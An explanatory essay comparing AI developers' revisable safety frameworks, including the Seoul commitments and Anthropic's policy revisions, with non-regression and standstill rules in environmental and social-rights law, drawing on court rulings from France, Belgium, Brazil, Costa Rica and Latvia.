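# One-way rules for corporate AI safety commitments: non-regression, standstill and ratchet clauses

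## What one-way rules are, and how AI safety frameworks get changed

A one-way rule, or ratchet rule, lets a party strengthen a commitment freely but weaken it only under strict conditions, or never. Legislators, judges and treaty negotiators have used such rules for decades, mostly to protect the environment, social rights and open trade. The same idea now comes up for companies that build advanced AI. Since 2023, a dozen of them have published policies on how they will handle severe risks from their models. They revise these policies often and sometimes weaken them. How well a one-way rule would prevent this depends on what the rule protects and on how companies behave once they know they cannot take a promise back.

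A hypothetical example makes the variants easier to tell apart. In January 2025, a company promises that outside experts will test each new model for two weeks before release. In January 2026, it lengthens the test to six weeks. A year later, it finds six weeks slow and expensive and wants to go back to two.

A *standstill* is a duty not to fall below the protection that existed on a fixed date. If that date is January 2025, when the company offered two weeks of testing, it may return to two weeks but may not cut the test to one. *Non-regression* is a duty not to fall below the protection in force now, so each improvement becomes the new floor. This rule blocks the return from six weeks to two, even though the company went to six voluntarily. A *progression duty* is a duty to make each new commitment stronger than the last. In its 2027 commitment, the company must offer more than six weeks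 or make the testing stronger in some other way.

Much of the difference comes from the *baseline*, the earlier state used to judge whether a change is a weakening. If the standstill had used January 2026 as its baseline date, it would have blocked the return to two weeks, just as non-regression does. The two rules would then give different results only if the company went up to eight weeks and later wanted to return to six.

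Lawyers do not use these names consistently. Sulyok (2023), writing on Hungarian constitutional law, notes that non-regression is also called "non-retrogression" and "non-derogation". In Hungary, the legislature may not weaken existing environmental protection unless the weakening is strictly necessary for a competing human right or constitutional objective, and proportionate to that aim. Conditions like these make up a *retrogression test*, and a step backwards is lawful if it meets them. Under such a test, the invented company might be allowed its two weeks if it showed, for instance, that the long test was delaying a fix for a dangerous flaw in the model already on sale, and that no smaller cut would be enough. Other formulations allow no exceptions. The glossary entry in InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression*, which draws on the French jurist Michel Prieur, classes protective environmental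 norms as rules that nobody may revoke.

One-way rules also differ in what they protect. A *measure-level rule* protects each specific safeguard or standard, so a company that requires six weeks of outside testing must keep all six. An *outcome-level rule* protects the level of safety reached and lets the safeguards change. The company could then cut outside testing to two weeks if, for example, new automated tests made up for the lost time and caught at least as many dangerous flaws. Rehbinder, in *The Non-Regression Principle under EU and German Water Law ‘On the Ground’*, takes environmental non-regression to cover the quality of the environment as well as the legislation, because keeping laws from being weakened is not an objective in itself.

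The outcome-level version is appealing for AI because a testing method can become outdated within months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already includes a commitment of this type. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company reserves the right to change the specifics of its protections but promises "equally or more robust measures over time". This promise is harder to check than a number of weeks, because deciding whether one set of defences is as robust as another takes judgement, and under a voluntary policy the company is the first to make that judgement. Treaties have a similar weakness. Mitchell and Munro observe in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* that non-regression clauses may leave open how to identify and measure a regression.

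### What a safety framework contains

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe AI risks, stating which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

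Most AI safety frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The developer names a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. The developer tests its models against the threshold. If a model has reached it, the developer secures the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy and run. It also limits how the model can be used, for example with filters that block dangerous requests. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer holds back the release. Some developers also promise to stop developing the model.

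Not every framework has all the parts. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, security for model weights in eleven, and capability thresholds in nine. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve include something about their own revision.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 per cent. Vague commitments are a problem for any one-way rule, because an outsider who cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise will also struggle to tell whether the next version is weaker.

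### The Seoul commitments

METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, while the later one covered twelve. Much of that growth probably resulted from an AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.) Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later.

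The commitments are voluntary, and each company works out the details for itself. According to the text archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They explain how their safeguards will keep risks within those limits and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

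METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had not published their promised frameworks by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Paragraph V comes closest in the text to a one-way rule. Signatories agree in it to "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement commitments i-iv", which cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and halting. This falls short of a progression duty because only the company's ability has to advance, and its promises may stay the same or weaken. A company could double its testing staff, satisfy paragraph V, and in the same month raise the threshold at which its safeguards apply. The paragraph also calls for additional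 safeguards as needed to keep risks below the "pre-defined thresholds", but the company defines those thresholds and nothing in the text stops it from changing them.

The preamble allows for this. It says signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", and a company that changes its approach must publish an update with its reasons, whether it has tightened its framework or loosened it. The commitments do set a low floor, since a framework with no thresholds and no process for halting would no longer meet them. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior minister in the British technology department, told Parliament that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company that had weakened its framework and published its reasons could fairly reply that it was standing by them.

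### Who changes a framework, and in which direction

Developers write and amend their own AI safety frameworks. Among the revision clauses collected by METR, those that name a body to approve changes all name one inside the company: the board of directors at Anthropic and Magic, and the executive leadership committee at G42. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now ask developers to publish reasons for changes, but developers still draft the changes themselves.

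Most of the clauses METR quotes describe change only as improvement, but none rules out a weaker version. Cohere will update its framework as it develops new best practices to advance safety. G42 comes closest to a progression duty, because once a model reaches a threshold, the company will define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards. Two companies anticipate that they may loosen their rules. Microsoft accepts that better science may "remove the need for existing requirements". Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, may raise its threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread without catastrophic risk.

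Revisions are also fairly common. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the first from September 2023 and five from 2026.

One worry about leaving all this to the developers is that safeguards take money and time, so a rival that skips them can release its model first. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. But they fear that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now use its retreat as an excuse for their own. A one-way rule that bound every developer would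 stop such retreats from spreading, but one that bound a single company would put it in the position Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

The opposite worry is that a company unable to loosen a commitment later has a reason to commit to less now. Promising less than one expects to deliver, to keep room for later, is known as *under-pledging*. The most direct testimony comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise this type of policy in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he always regarded the original policy as a first version, while many people saw any less binding revision as inherently dishonourable. Had he shared that view, he says, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start.

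This is one man's account of what he would have done, and he wrote it to defend a loosening he had promoted, so it deserves somewhat less weight. But no rule forbade Anthropic to loosen anything, so Karnofsky is describing the effect of disapproval alone. A binding prohibition would presumably have a stronger effect on whoever drafts the first version.

The invented company shows how the two worries trade off. Suppose it releases one model a year. Without a rule, it tests for six weeks in 2026 and two weeks in every later year. Under a non-regression rule, it knows it can't reverse an increase, so it goes up to only three weeks in 2026 and stays there. After three models, the company has done more testing in total without the rule, ten weeks against nine. After five, it has done more with the rule, fifteen weeks against fourteen, and the later weeks are also worth more if later models are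 more dangerous. But if the company is so afraid of being bound that it stays at two weeks, the rule has removed four weeks of testing in 2026 and added none afterwards.

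## Environmental non-regression in the courts of France, Belgium and Latin America

Environmental lawyers argued about binding future decision-makers well before AI companies had safety frameworks. The best-known advocate of a one-way rule in this field is Michel Prieur, the jurist behind the InforMEA glossary definition. His 2012 article *Non-regression in environmental law* starts with how governments weaken protection. They rarely announce it, because they expect voters and campaign groups to object. Instead, they cut back public consultation and call it simplification, or amend a rule until it has little effect. Prieur wanted a principle that judges could apply against such changes, alongside established ones such as "polluter pays".

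Prieur bases his main legal argument on human rights. Lawyers read the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 as requiring steady progress in the rights they protect, and the UN committee on social rights has condemned deliberate steps backwards. Prieur reasons that if a healthy environment is a human right, the same logic covers environmental law. He considers the argument stronger now that more than 150 national constitutions, the UN Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly recognise such a right (Prieur 2023).

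One objection to a one-way rule is that it binds later majorities, which could normally repeal what an earlier parliament enacted. Prieur takes this objection seriously, quoting Thomas Paine, who denied that any generation could bind posterity for ever, and a French draft declaration of 1793, under which no generation could subject future ones to its laws. He then departs from the draft's usual meaning and uses it to support non-regression, because a generation that repeals environmental protection leaves a more degraded environment to later generations and so also imposes its choices on them.

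This reply works well for irreversible damage, because re-enacting a repealed law can't bring back a species that has gone extinct. It works much less well for a useless rule, because repealing that rule imposes nothing on anyone. Prieur seems to accept this. He opens by asking whether environmental law should be impossible to repeal, but he ends by allowing states to take a species off the endangered list once it has recovered, or to lift a ban on a pollutant once someone shows that it is harmless. By then he is defending a rule about outcomes, under which legislators may rewrite the texts as long as the new version doesn't worsen pollution or the loss of biodiversity. He says the government should prove this in a special chapter of the impact study for each bill or decree.

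Prieur and his allies tried to get the principle into the final declaration of the UN's Rio+20 conference in 2012. The Group of 77 developing countries and China proposed it, and the United States, Japan and Canada opposed it. Brazil, which chaired the conference, had the phrase "principle of non-regression" taken out. The final text instead called it critical that states "do not backtrack" from their commitment to the 1992 Earth Summit. That promise is closer to a standstill with 1992 as its baseline, though Prieur thinks the two phrases mean the same.

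### How France adopted the principle

France wrote non-regression into its Environment Code in August 2016, more than two years after the government had introduced the bill without it. López Ramón (2016), in *La aceptación legislativa del principio de no regresión ambiental en Francia*, traces the debate through both houses. When deputies first proposed the principle in 2014, the environment minister, Ségolène Royal, said that the government shared its philosophy but feared intractable lawsuits that would block projects. The lower house instead asked the government for a report on the idea, but the Senate rejected that request too in January 2016.

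The senators' objections apply to one-way rules in general. One complained that the principle would make it impossible to reverse a bad decision or adapt to changed circumstances. Another asked whether every environmental law is good by definition, so that legislators may only raise its thresholds. Many of their examples involved animals, such as wolves and cormorants becoming too numerous or beaver dams causing floods, and López Ramón teases the senators for defending their right to hunt. The same objection appears in an amendment in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, which says that measures to protect a species would become irreversible, whatever scientists later learned about it.

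In March 2016 the government dropped its opposition, and the lower house passed the principle with almost no debate. The wording in *Amendement n° 903* (Gaillard, 2016) contained no exception. Three months later Geneviève Gaillard, who was steering the bill through the lower house, added a proviso on scientific knowledge. A joint committee of the two houses split seven to seven, the Senate rejected the principle again, and the lower house used its right to make the final decision.

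Under article L. 110-1 II 9° of the Environment Code, the protection that environmental statutes and regulations provide "can only be the subject of constant improvement", taking account of current scientific and technical knowledge. Gaillard's proviso about current knowledge answers part of the senators' complaint, because it gives the government an argument for relaxing the protection of wolves if biologists find that they have recovered. The proviso doesn't mention cost, hardship or a change of political priorities. French judges have applied the article as a non-regression rule rather than a duty to progress, despite the words "constant improvement", and have allowed changes that improved nothing.

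### Why the principle binds ministers but not Parliament

Opposition parliamentarians challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, the body that checks French statutes against the constitution. They objected to the non-regression principle whether or not it bound Parliament. If it did, an ordinary statute would be limiting the legislature, which only the constitution may do. If it didn't, it was an empty declaration, and French statutes are supposed to contain rules.

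According to an analysis in the Sénat's *Décisions n° 2016-735 et 2016-737 DC du 4 août 2016* (2016), the Conseil held that the principle binds the "regulatory power", meaning the ministers and other authorities who issue decrees and orders. They must respect it within the limits of the statutes on each subject. The principle therefore has legal force without binding Parliament. The Conseil added that Parliament may still amend or repeal measures that it adopted provisionally as a precaution while the science was uncertain.

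In French law, a decree ranks below a statute, so a minister who weakens protection by decree can breach the non-regression principle in the Environment Code. A new statute has the same rank as the Code, and the later one prevails. The deputies Besson-Moreau, Alauzet and colleagues gave this as their reason for wanting to move the principle into the Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional rank and would bind Parliament too. The lower house rejected a similar proposal from Lambert, in *Amendement n° CD17*. It also rejected a proposal from Gosselin, Dumont and colleagues, in *Amendement n° 1006*, to delete the principle from the Code by ordinary law.

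The deletion would have been legal. The French principle lasts only as long as no majority wants to remove it, and the same would be true of a one-way rule that an AI company wrote into its own safety framework. The board could hold its managers to the rule, but it could also repeal the rule at its next meeting.

### The Allier Nature ruling

On 11 August 2016, three days after the new law, the government issued a decree changing which construction projects need an environmental assessment. Some projects always need one, while for others an environmental authority decides case by case. The decree loosened the requirement for several types of project, and a local campaign group, the Fédération Allier Nature, challenged the changes for motor-racing tracks and for sports and leisure facilities.

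*Fédération Allier Nature* (2017) became the leading case. It was decided by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which is separate from the Conseil constitutionnel. The court struck down half of what the group had challenged.

| Type of project | Before the decree | After the decree | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor tracks of 4 hectares or more | Mandatory assessment | Case-by-case review | Upheld the change |
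| Motor tracks under 4 hectares | Case-by-case review | No assessment | Struck the change down |
| Leisure facilities for more than 5,000 people | Mandatory assessment | Case-by-case review | Upheld the change |
| Leisure facilities for 1,001 to 5,000 people | Case-by-case review | No assessment | Struck the change down |

The judges took the rules in force just before the decree as their baseline. They asked whether projects likely to have notable effects on the environment would still be assessed, not whether each project would face the same procedure as before, since large tracks plainly would not. They found that large projects likely to have such effects would still be assessed, because the Environment Code requires it and the authority's case-by-case review exists to identify them. Replacing a mandatory assessment with this review was therefore not in itself a regression.

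A complete exemption is different, because nobody reviews the project. The court held that the government may exempt a type of project only if that type is unlikely to have notable effects on the environment or human health, given its nature, size and location and the current state of knowledge. The exemptions for small racetracks and mid-sized leisure facilities failed this test. The decree exempted every small racetrack regardless of location, even though one built next to fragile soil or a rare plant could do notable damage.

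This wording puts most of the burden on the government, because an exemption stands only if a whole class of projects is harmless. The group still had to give the judges a reason for doubt, which it did by pointing to sites with vulnerable soils, animals or plants, but it did not have to name a particular track that had caused harm.

The half of the ruling that favoured the government is less convincing. The judges assumed that case-by-case review catches the projects that matter, but it presumably misses some that a mandatory assessment would have caught. They cited no evidence on how often this happens. They treated the two procedures as equivalent because the law sets the same goal for both, but a shared goal does not show what the authority finds in practice.

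The remedy was also less precise than the reasoning, because the court just deleted the two size limits from the decree. Read literally, the remaining text sent every leisure facility to case-by-case review, apparently including those for fewer than 1,000 people, which the old rules had exempted. The government had tried to loosen the rules for small projects, but the ruling left them stricter than before, at least on paper.

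Under the same test, an AI company that had sent every new model to outside experts could switch to a short screening of each model, as long as the risky ones still went to the experts. It could not exempt all its small models without showing that small models are harmless as a class.

The non-regression principle applies only to general rules. Six days after the Allier Nature ruling, the Tribunal administratif de La Réunion (2017) held that opponents of an animal park could not invoke the principle directly against its permit, because a permit is an individual decision and the principle binds those who make regulations. An official can therefore lower protection in practice, without breaching the principle, by granting generous permits under an unchanged regulation. A company can likewise leave the text of its AI framework alone and apply it more leniently to the next model.

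### When Parliament itself goes backwards

The 2016 French law that introduced non-regression also banned neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that harm bees. The ban began in September 2018, with limited exemptions possible until July 2020. That summer, aphids spread a viral disease through France's sugar beet. Parliament then voted to allow the insecticides again.

The Environment Code did not help opponents because no minister had weakened environmental protection by decree. Opposition senators instead asked the Conseil constitutionnel to find a non-regression principle in article 2 of the Charter for the Environment, which gives everyone a duty to help preserve and enhance the environment. They proposed a mild version, under which Parliament could still reduce legal protection if it gave sufficient justification.

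The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-809 DC of 10 December 2020* (2020) did not adopt it, and the official summary attached to the decision describes this as an implicit refusal. But the Conseil applied limits that come close to what the senators had wanted and are in effect a retrogression test, though it doesn't call them that. Parliament may amend or repeal environmental laws, but it must take the article 2 duty into account, and it may not strip the right to a healthy environment of its legal guarantees. Any limit on that right must serve a constitutional requirement or the general interest, and must be proportionate to its aim.

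The judges accepted that neonicotinoids harm pollinating insects and birds, affect water and soil, and pose risks to human health, but they upheld the law because Parliament had drawn the exemption narrowly. It covered only sugar beet, where a serious threat to farms and sugar factories gave Parliament a general-interest reason to act. It was to end on 1 July 2023, to allow time to develop alternatives. Two ministers had to authorise each use jointly after consulting a supervisory board, and European emergency rules limited each authorisation to 120 days. Farmers could use treated seeds but could not spray, and for a time afterwards they could not plant flowers or crops that attract bees on the same land.

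The law left ministers to list the banned substances by decree, and deputies feared that a minister might quietly leave one off. The challengers won on this point, because the Conseil read the law as giving ministers no power to do that.

The Conseil demanded little evidence, however. The deputies argued that the government's impact study contained substantial errors about crop losses and failed to list alternatives to the insecticides. The Conseil noted that the study covered the topics the law requires and dismissed the complaint. Prieur had in mind a far more demanding impact study, in which a government would have to show with environmental indicators that it was not going backwards. In 2020 the Conseil required the government to give a respectable reason and build in limits, but did not require anyone to measure the harm.

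In an earlier case, the Conseil d'État (2019) found that a decree allowing officials to depart from certain rules violated neither the constitution's provision on experiments nor the statute, because the decree was limited in scope and duration and its conditions were precise.

In 2025 Parliament passed the Duplomb law, which was meant to remove constraints on farmers and allowed new exemptions from the insecticide ban. The Conseil constitutionnel struck the exemptions down on 7 August. According to *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2025-891 DC del 7 agosto 2025* (2025), a note by the research service of Italy's constitutional court, the exemptions covered all crops and had no fixed end, and so removed legal guarantees of the right to a healthy environment. A committee record from the Assemblée nationale describes the same two defects. The constitutional standard had not changed since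 2020, but this time Parliament left out most of the limits.

Legislators responded with a bill that named both the crops and the substances. The Conseil d'État gave an opinion on it in its other role as adviser on draft laws. The bill would have allowed acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, which works similarly to neonicotinoids, on cherries, apples and hazelnuts. The exemption would have applied only where production was seriously threatened, and would have lasted three years with no renewal.

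The question returned to the Conseil constitutionnel in August 2026 with an emergency farming law. Notre Affaire à Tous (2026) and other campaign groups filed a brief that invoked the Charter against the law's article on neonicotinoids and described the harm done by the same two substances, acetamiprid and flupyradifurone. They appear to have lost. In a joint statement, *Loi d'urgence agricole* (2026), Jeunes Agriculteurs and the farmers' union FNSEA welcomed a decision that upheld nearly the whole law, and they listed the use of both substances among the gains. Both organisations had wanted the law, so their statement is better evidence of the result than of the judges' reasons.

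By that account, Parliament reopened the ban three times in six years and the Conseil stopped it once. The constitutional limits still constrain Parliament. The 2020 exemption was far narrower than the 2025 one, and the bill that followed the 2025 ruling copied much of the 2020 design. But a series of temporary exemptions can continue for a long time, because the Conseil reviews each one separately and each may be proportionate on its own. A developer under a similar rule could suspend a safeguard for one named model until a fixed date, but could not give itself an open-ended power to waive it.

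### Belgium: significant reductions and a delayed car ban

Belgian judges can enforce a one-way rule directly against a legislature. Article 23 of the Belgian Constitution guarantees economic, social and cultural rights, including the right to the protection of a healthy environment. The Constitutional Court has read into the article an unwritten prohibition on regression, which it calls *standstill*. A legislature may not significantly reduce the level of protection that existing legislation offers unless reasons of general interest justify the reduction.

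Despite the name, this is closer to non-regression as defined earlier, because the Court compares a new law with the legislation it replaces. The Court also allows exceptions. The Belgian lawyer Isabelle Hachez calls standstill a "relative irreversibility" in the title of her 2008 book.

Because of the word "significantly", judges don't have to examine every small adjustment, and a legislature can correct details without having to defend each one. But a legislature may also make five small cuts, none of them significant alone, that together reduce protection as much as one large cut. Whether judges catch this depends on how far back they are willing to look for their baseline. The legislature's reasons matter only after a challenger has persuaded the judges that the reduction is significant.

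Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the test to the Brussels low-emission zone. The region bans the most polluting vehicles in stages, on a timetable it published years ahead. In January 2025 the ban was due to extend to diesel cars in the Euro 5 emissions class and petrol cars in the Euro 2 class, but a few months earlier the regional parliament postponed this stage until January 2027. Campaigners and residents challenged the postponement, and the court suspended it in September 2025. The judges considered that two more years of dirtier air significantly reduced the protection of health and the environment. They were not persuaded by the argument that drivers needed more time to adapt.

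The new stage had not yet applied to any driver, and the regional parliament's vote to delay it did not immediately worsen the air in Brussels. The Court still counted the delay as a step backwards, because the legislation in force already set a date for that stage. The baseline thus included an improvement that the legislature had scheduled but that had not yet happened. If judges treated an AI framework this way, a company that had promised better security for its model weights by a certain date could not freely postpone that date, even if its current security stayed the same.

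This makes a scheduled improvement worth more to the public, because the legislature can't casually abandon it. But it also gives the legislature a reason to promise less, by publishing a slower timetable or none at all. The ruling came more than eight months after the stage should have started, so drivers had already benefited from the postponement for that long. The ruling was also only interim. To suspend a law, the Court needs a serious argument against it and a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair, and it gives its final judgment separately.

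### Latin America: a treaty principle and three courts

Latin American and Caribbean states included non-regression in the Escazú Agreement of 2018, a treaty on public access to environmental information, participation in environmental decisions and access to the courts. Article 3(c) lists non-regression and progressive realisation among the principles that guide governments in implementing the agreement. The article doesn't define regression or set out a test for it. Because the agreement is about procedure, the article applies more directly to a government that shortens a public consultation than to one that raises a pollution limit. In the best-known cases on weakened protection, national judges have relied mainly on their own countries' constitutions and laws.

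In September 2020, Brazil's National Environment Council (CONAMA), a federal body that sets environmental standards by resolution, repealed three of its older resolutions at once. Two protected sensitive land such as mangroves, coastal scrub and the strips around reservoirs, and the third covered permits for irrigation projects. Political parties challenged the repeal before the Supreme Federal Court in three cases (ADPF 747 to 749). The government argued that newer legislation, in particular the Forest Code of 2012, had made the old resolutions obsolete, so repealing them took away nothing of value.

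An outcome-level rule invites this sort of defence, because repealing a resolution harms nobody if other rules already protect the mangroves to the same degree. The judges didn't accept that the other rules did so. In their view, repealing the resolutions without replacing them left a gap in the protection that the constitution requires the state to provide. The Court suspended the repeal within weeks and later struck it down, which brought the three resolutions back into force.

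The same challenge also covered a new CONAMA resolution on burning waste in cement kilns. The Court sided with the government on that resolution because it regulated the activity. The challengers could not win merely by showing that CONAMA had changed its standards in a direction they disliked. The Court ruled against the change that removed control altogether and allowed the one that left some control in place, the same distinction as in the Allier Nature case.

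Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber has put the burden of proof more clearly on the state. A 2014 law removed long-inhabited land from the Gandoca-Manzanillo wildlife refuge on the Caribbean coast. Costa Rican environmental law lets the legislature shrink a protected area only after technical studies have justified the reduction. In 2019 the Chamber struck down the removal because the legislature had not based it on such studies, so opponents didn't have to prove that it would harm the refuge.

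A requirement like this is easier for a court to apply than comparing two levels of protection, since judges can see whether a study exists without deciding how much a hectare of wetland is worth. But a legislature may commission a study that supports what it already wants. The Costa Rican ruling also left the legislature free to try again with better evidence. The same requirement would suit AI frameworks fairly well, at least as a minimum. A company would have to publish its evidence before it weakened a safeguard, and an outsider would not need access to the model to check that it had done so.

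The most general statement comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 on the climate emergency, which Chile and Colombia requested and the Court published in July 2025. The Court said that any setback in climate or environmental policy that affects human rights must be exceptional, justified by objective criteria, necessary and proportionate. It came to this position through its case law on social rights. In a 2012 article, Prieur had already cited the Court's 2009 judgment in Acevedo Buendía, a dispute over pensions in Peru, as support for environmental non-regression.

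Like the Costa Rican Chamber, the opinion requires the state to justify weakening a rule, but a study alone is not enough. The state must also show that the weakening was necessary, which it could fail to do even with excellent evidence that a weaker rule would save money. An advisory opinion settles no dispute, so this one will change the outcome of cases only if judges in the region apply its test when a government next repeals a protection.

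## When cuts to social rights can be justified

The idea that a state must justify a step backwards comes largely from the law of social rights, such as the rights to a pension, health care, housing and schooling. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966. Because these rights cost money, a poor state can't provide all of them as soon as it joins. Article 2(1) obliges each state to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards achieving the rights in full over time. Lawyers call this *progressive realization*.

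A government could abuse that wording by endlessly promising to fulfil the rights later. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, ruled out this reading in *General comment No. 3* (1990), one of its published interpretations of the treaty. It called progressive realization a "necessary flexibility device" but said that states must move towards the goal "as expeditiously and effectively as possible".

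A state that must advance as fast as its resources allow seems to breach that duty if it chooses to retreat, so there is a presumption against deliberate cuts. Under paragraph 9, a deliberate step backwards requires "the most careful consideration", and the state must justify it by reference to all the rights in the Covenant and to the full use of its available resources. A government might therefore defend a pension cut by showing that it needed the money to keep hospitals open, but showing only that the cut saved money would not be enough.

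The Committee also set a *minimum core*, the essential level of each right that every state must provide. If a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the state is presumed to be failing in its duties. It can cite a lack of resources as a defence only if it shows that it made every effort to meet these needs first.

A rich state with generous pensions could halve them without leaving anyone hungry. This would not breach the minimum core, which depends on what people need. The state would still have to justify the cut, because the presumption against cuts depends on what people already have.

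### The six criteria

The Committee gave its fullest version of the test in *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on social security. Paragraph 42 sets out a "strong presumption" that backward steps are prohibited and puts the burden of proof on the state. The Committee then lists six matters it will examine.

The first criterion is whether the state had a *reasonable justification*. The document does not define this, but elsewhere it warns against treating social security mainly as an instrument of economic or financial policy. The second is whether the state *examined alternatives* comprehensively, which takes more than mentioning a few in a debate. The third is genuine *participation*, which means the people affected must be able to discuss the alternatives as well as the proposed cut. A consultation held after ministers have made up their minds would presumably fail.

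The fourth criterion is *non-discrimination*, which covers indirect effects too. A cut to benefits for part-time workers might discriminate indirectly if most of them are women. Under the fifth, *no sustained harm to the right*, the Committee looks at whether the measure will have a lasting impact on the right, unreasonably affect entitlements people have already acquired, or leave anyone below the essential minimum. The sixth and last is *independent review* of the measure within the country.

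An outsider can check much of this from minutes, studies and consultation records, particularly the criteria on alternatives, participation and review. Deciding whether a reason is good enough or a loss unreasonable takes more judgement. The Committee also doesn't say how much weight each criterion carries, so it is unclear whether a state can justify a cut that will do lasting harm if it consulted everyone and studied every option.

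### How the 2012 letter relaxed the test

After the financial crisis of 2008, many governments cut social spending to reduce their deficits. In *Letter dated 16 May 2012* (2012), sent to all states in the Covenant, the Committee's chairperson accepted that some adjustments are "at times inevitable" and set four requirements for them. The policy must be temporary and last only as long as the crisis. It must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm economic, social and cultural rights more. It must not discriminate, and the state must use all possible measures, including taxes, to keep disadvantaged people from bearing a disproportionate share of the burden. The state must also identify the minimum core of these rights and protect it at all times.

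Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, argues that this was a large concession. States already had to avoid discrimination and protect the minimum core whether or not they were cutting anything, so the only conditions specific to backward steps are that they be temporary and that they be necessary and proportionate. The letter does not separately require participation, independent review or a comprehensive examination of alternatives, although a state can hardly show that every other policy would be worse without looking at some of them.

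Warwick also objects that the letter introduces something close to an emergency exception for the rights people need most in a crisis. Some human rights treaties let states suspend certain rights in an emergency, but this Covenant has no such clause, and the Committee used to apply the same test in good years and bad.

The phrase "necessary and proportionate" is also ambiguous. Suppose a government cuts pensions by a tenth to reduce its deficit during an economic crisis. On a strict reading, it must show that leaving pensions alone would have hurt social rights more, perhaps because the state would have run out of money for hospitals. On a looser reading, the cut only has to be proportionate to the crisis and take due account of social rights. Warwick thinks the looser reading is closer to what the Committee meant, and he worries that it lets economic needs override rights.

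The letter is stricter than the 2008 criteria in requiring every cut to be temporary. Under the 2008 criteria, a cut's lasting impact was one factor among several, so a permanent cut could in principle have passed.

The letter's legal status is doubtful, since it is not a formal interpretation of the treaty. Of the 54 states examined after its release, Warwick counts ten that the Committee either reminded of the letter or assessed using its wording. In a 2016 statement, the Committee repeated most of the letter's conditions and then listed the older criteria for social security. The letter therefore seems to have loosened the older test without replacing it.

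### Latvia's pension cuts

In June 2009 the Latvian parliament, the Saeima, cut old-age pensions by 10 per cent, and by 70 per cent for working pensioners. The cuts began two weeks later and were to last until the end of 2012. Latvia was in a deep recession, with output in the first half of 2009 almost a fifth lower than a year before. It also depended on a rescue loan led by the International Monetary Fund and the European Union, which *No pension cuts* (DW, 2009) put at 7.5 billion euros.

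Pensioners and members of parliament challenged the cuts, and the Constitutional Court of Latvia struck them down that December in *Judgment in the case No. 2009-43-01* (2009). The court applied the Latvian constitution, using the Committee's general comments as guidance. The judges agreed with the government that keeping the pension system solvent was a legitimate aim and that the cuts helped achieve it, even though the reduction for working pensioners had saved less than planned.

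The cuts failed the test of whether the state could have achieved the same aim with less harm. The government said that its lenders had required them. The judges found promises to make these exact cuts in the loan documents, but no evidence that the lenders had asked for them. The lenders had wanted 500 million lats of savings and had let Latvia choose where to make them. In effect, ministers were presenting their own promise as an outside constraint. The Court added that decisions of such importance belonged to parliament, so ministers could not use their commitments to lenders to justify restricting a constitutional right.

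The welfare ministry admitted that it had not had time to consider alternatives. Members of parliament had suggested raising social insurance contributions or protecting a minimum pension, but the judges found that nobody had analysed these proposals. The government pointed to an agreement signed by the national pensioners' federation, but the federation told the Court that the decision had already been made by then. Two days before the agreement, the federation and the welfare minister had settled on a milder cut, but the cabinet did not approve it. Even the explanatory note to the bill warned that the cuts might be unconstitutional and said that the government had not consulted experts.

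*Protecting pensions against austerity measures in Latvia*, from Social Protection and Human Rights, reports that the Court also criticised the lack of an adequate transition period and of any plan to compensate pensioners later. The Court ordered parliament to draw up a repayment plan by March 2010. The prime minister, Valdis Dombrovskis, complained to Baltic Reports that "We will just go bankrupt if we observe all legal norms", but said that the government would comply.

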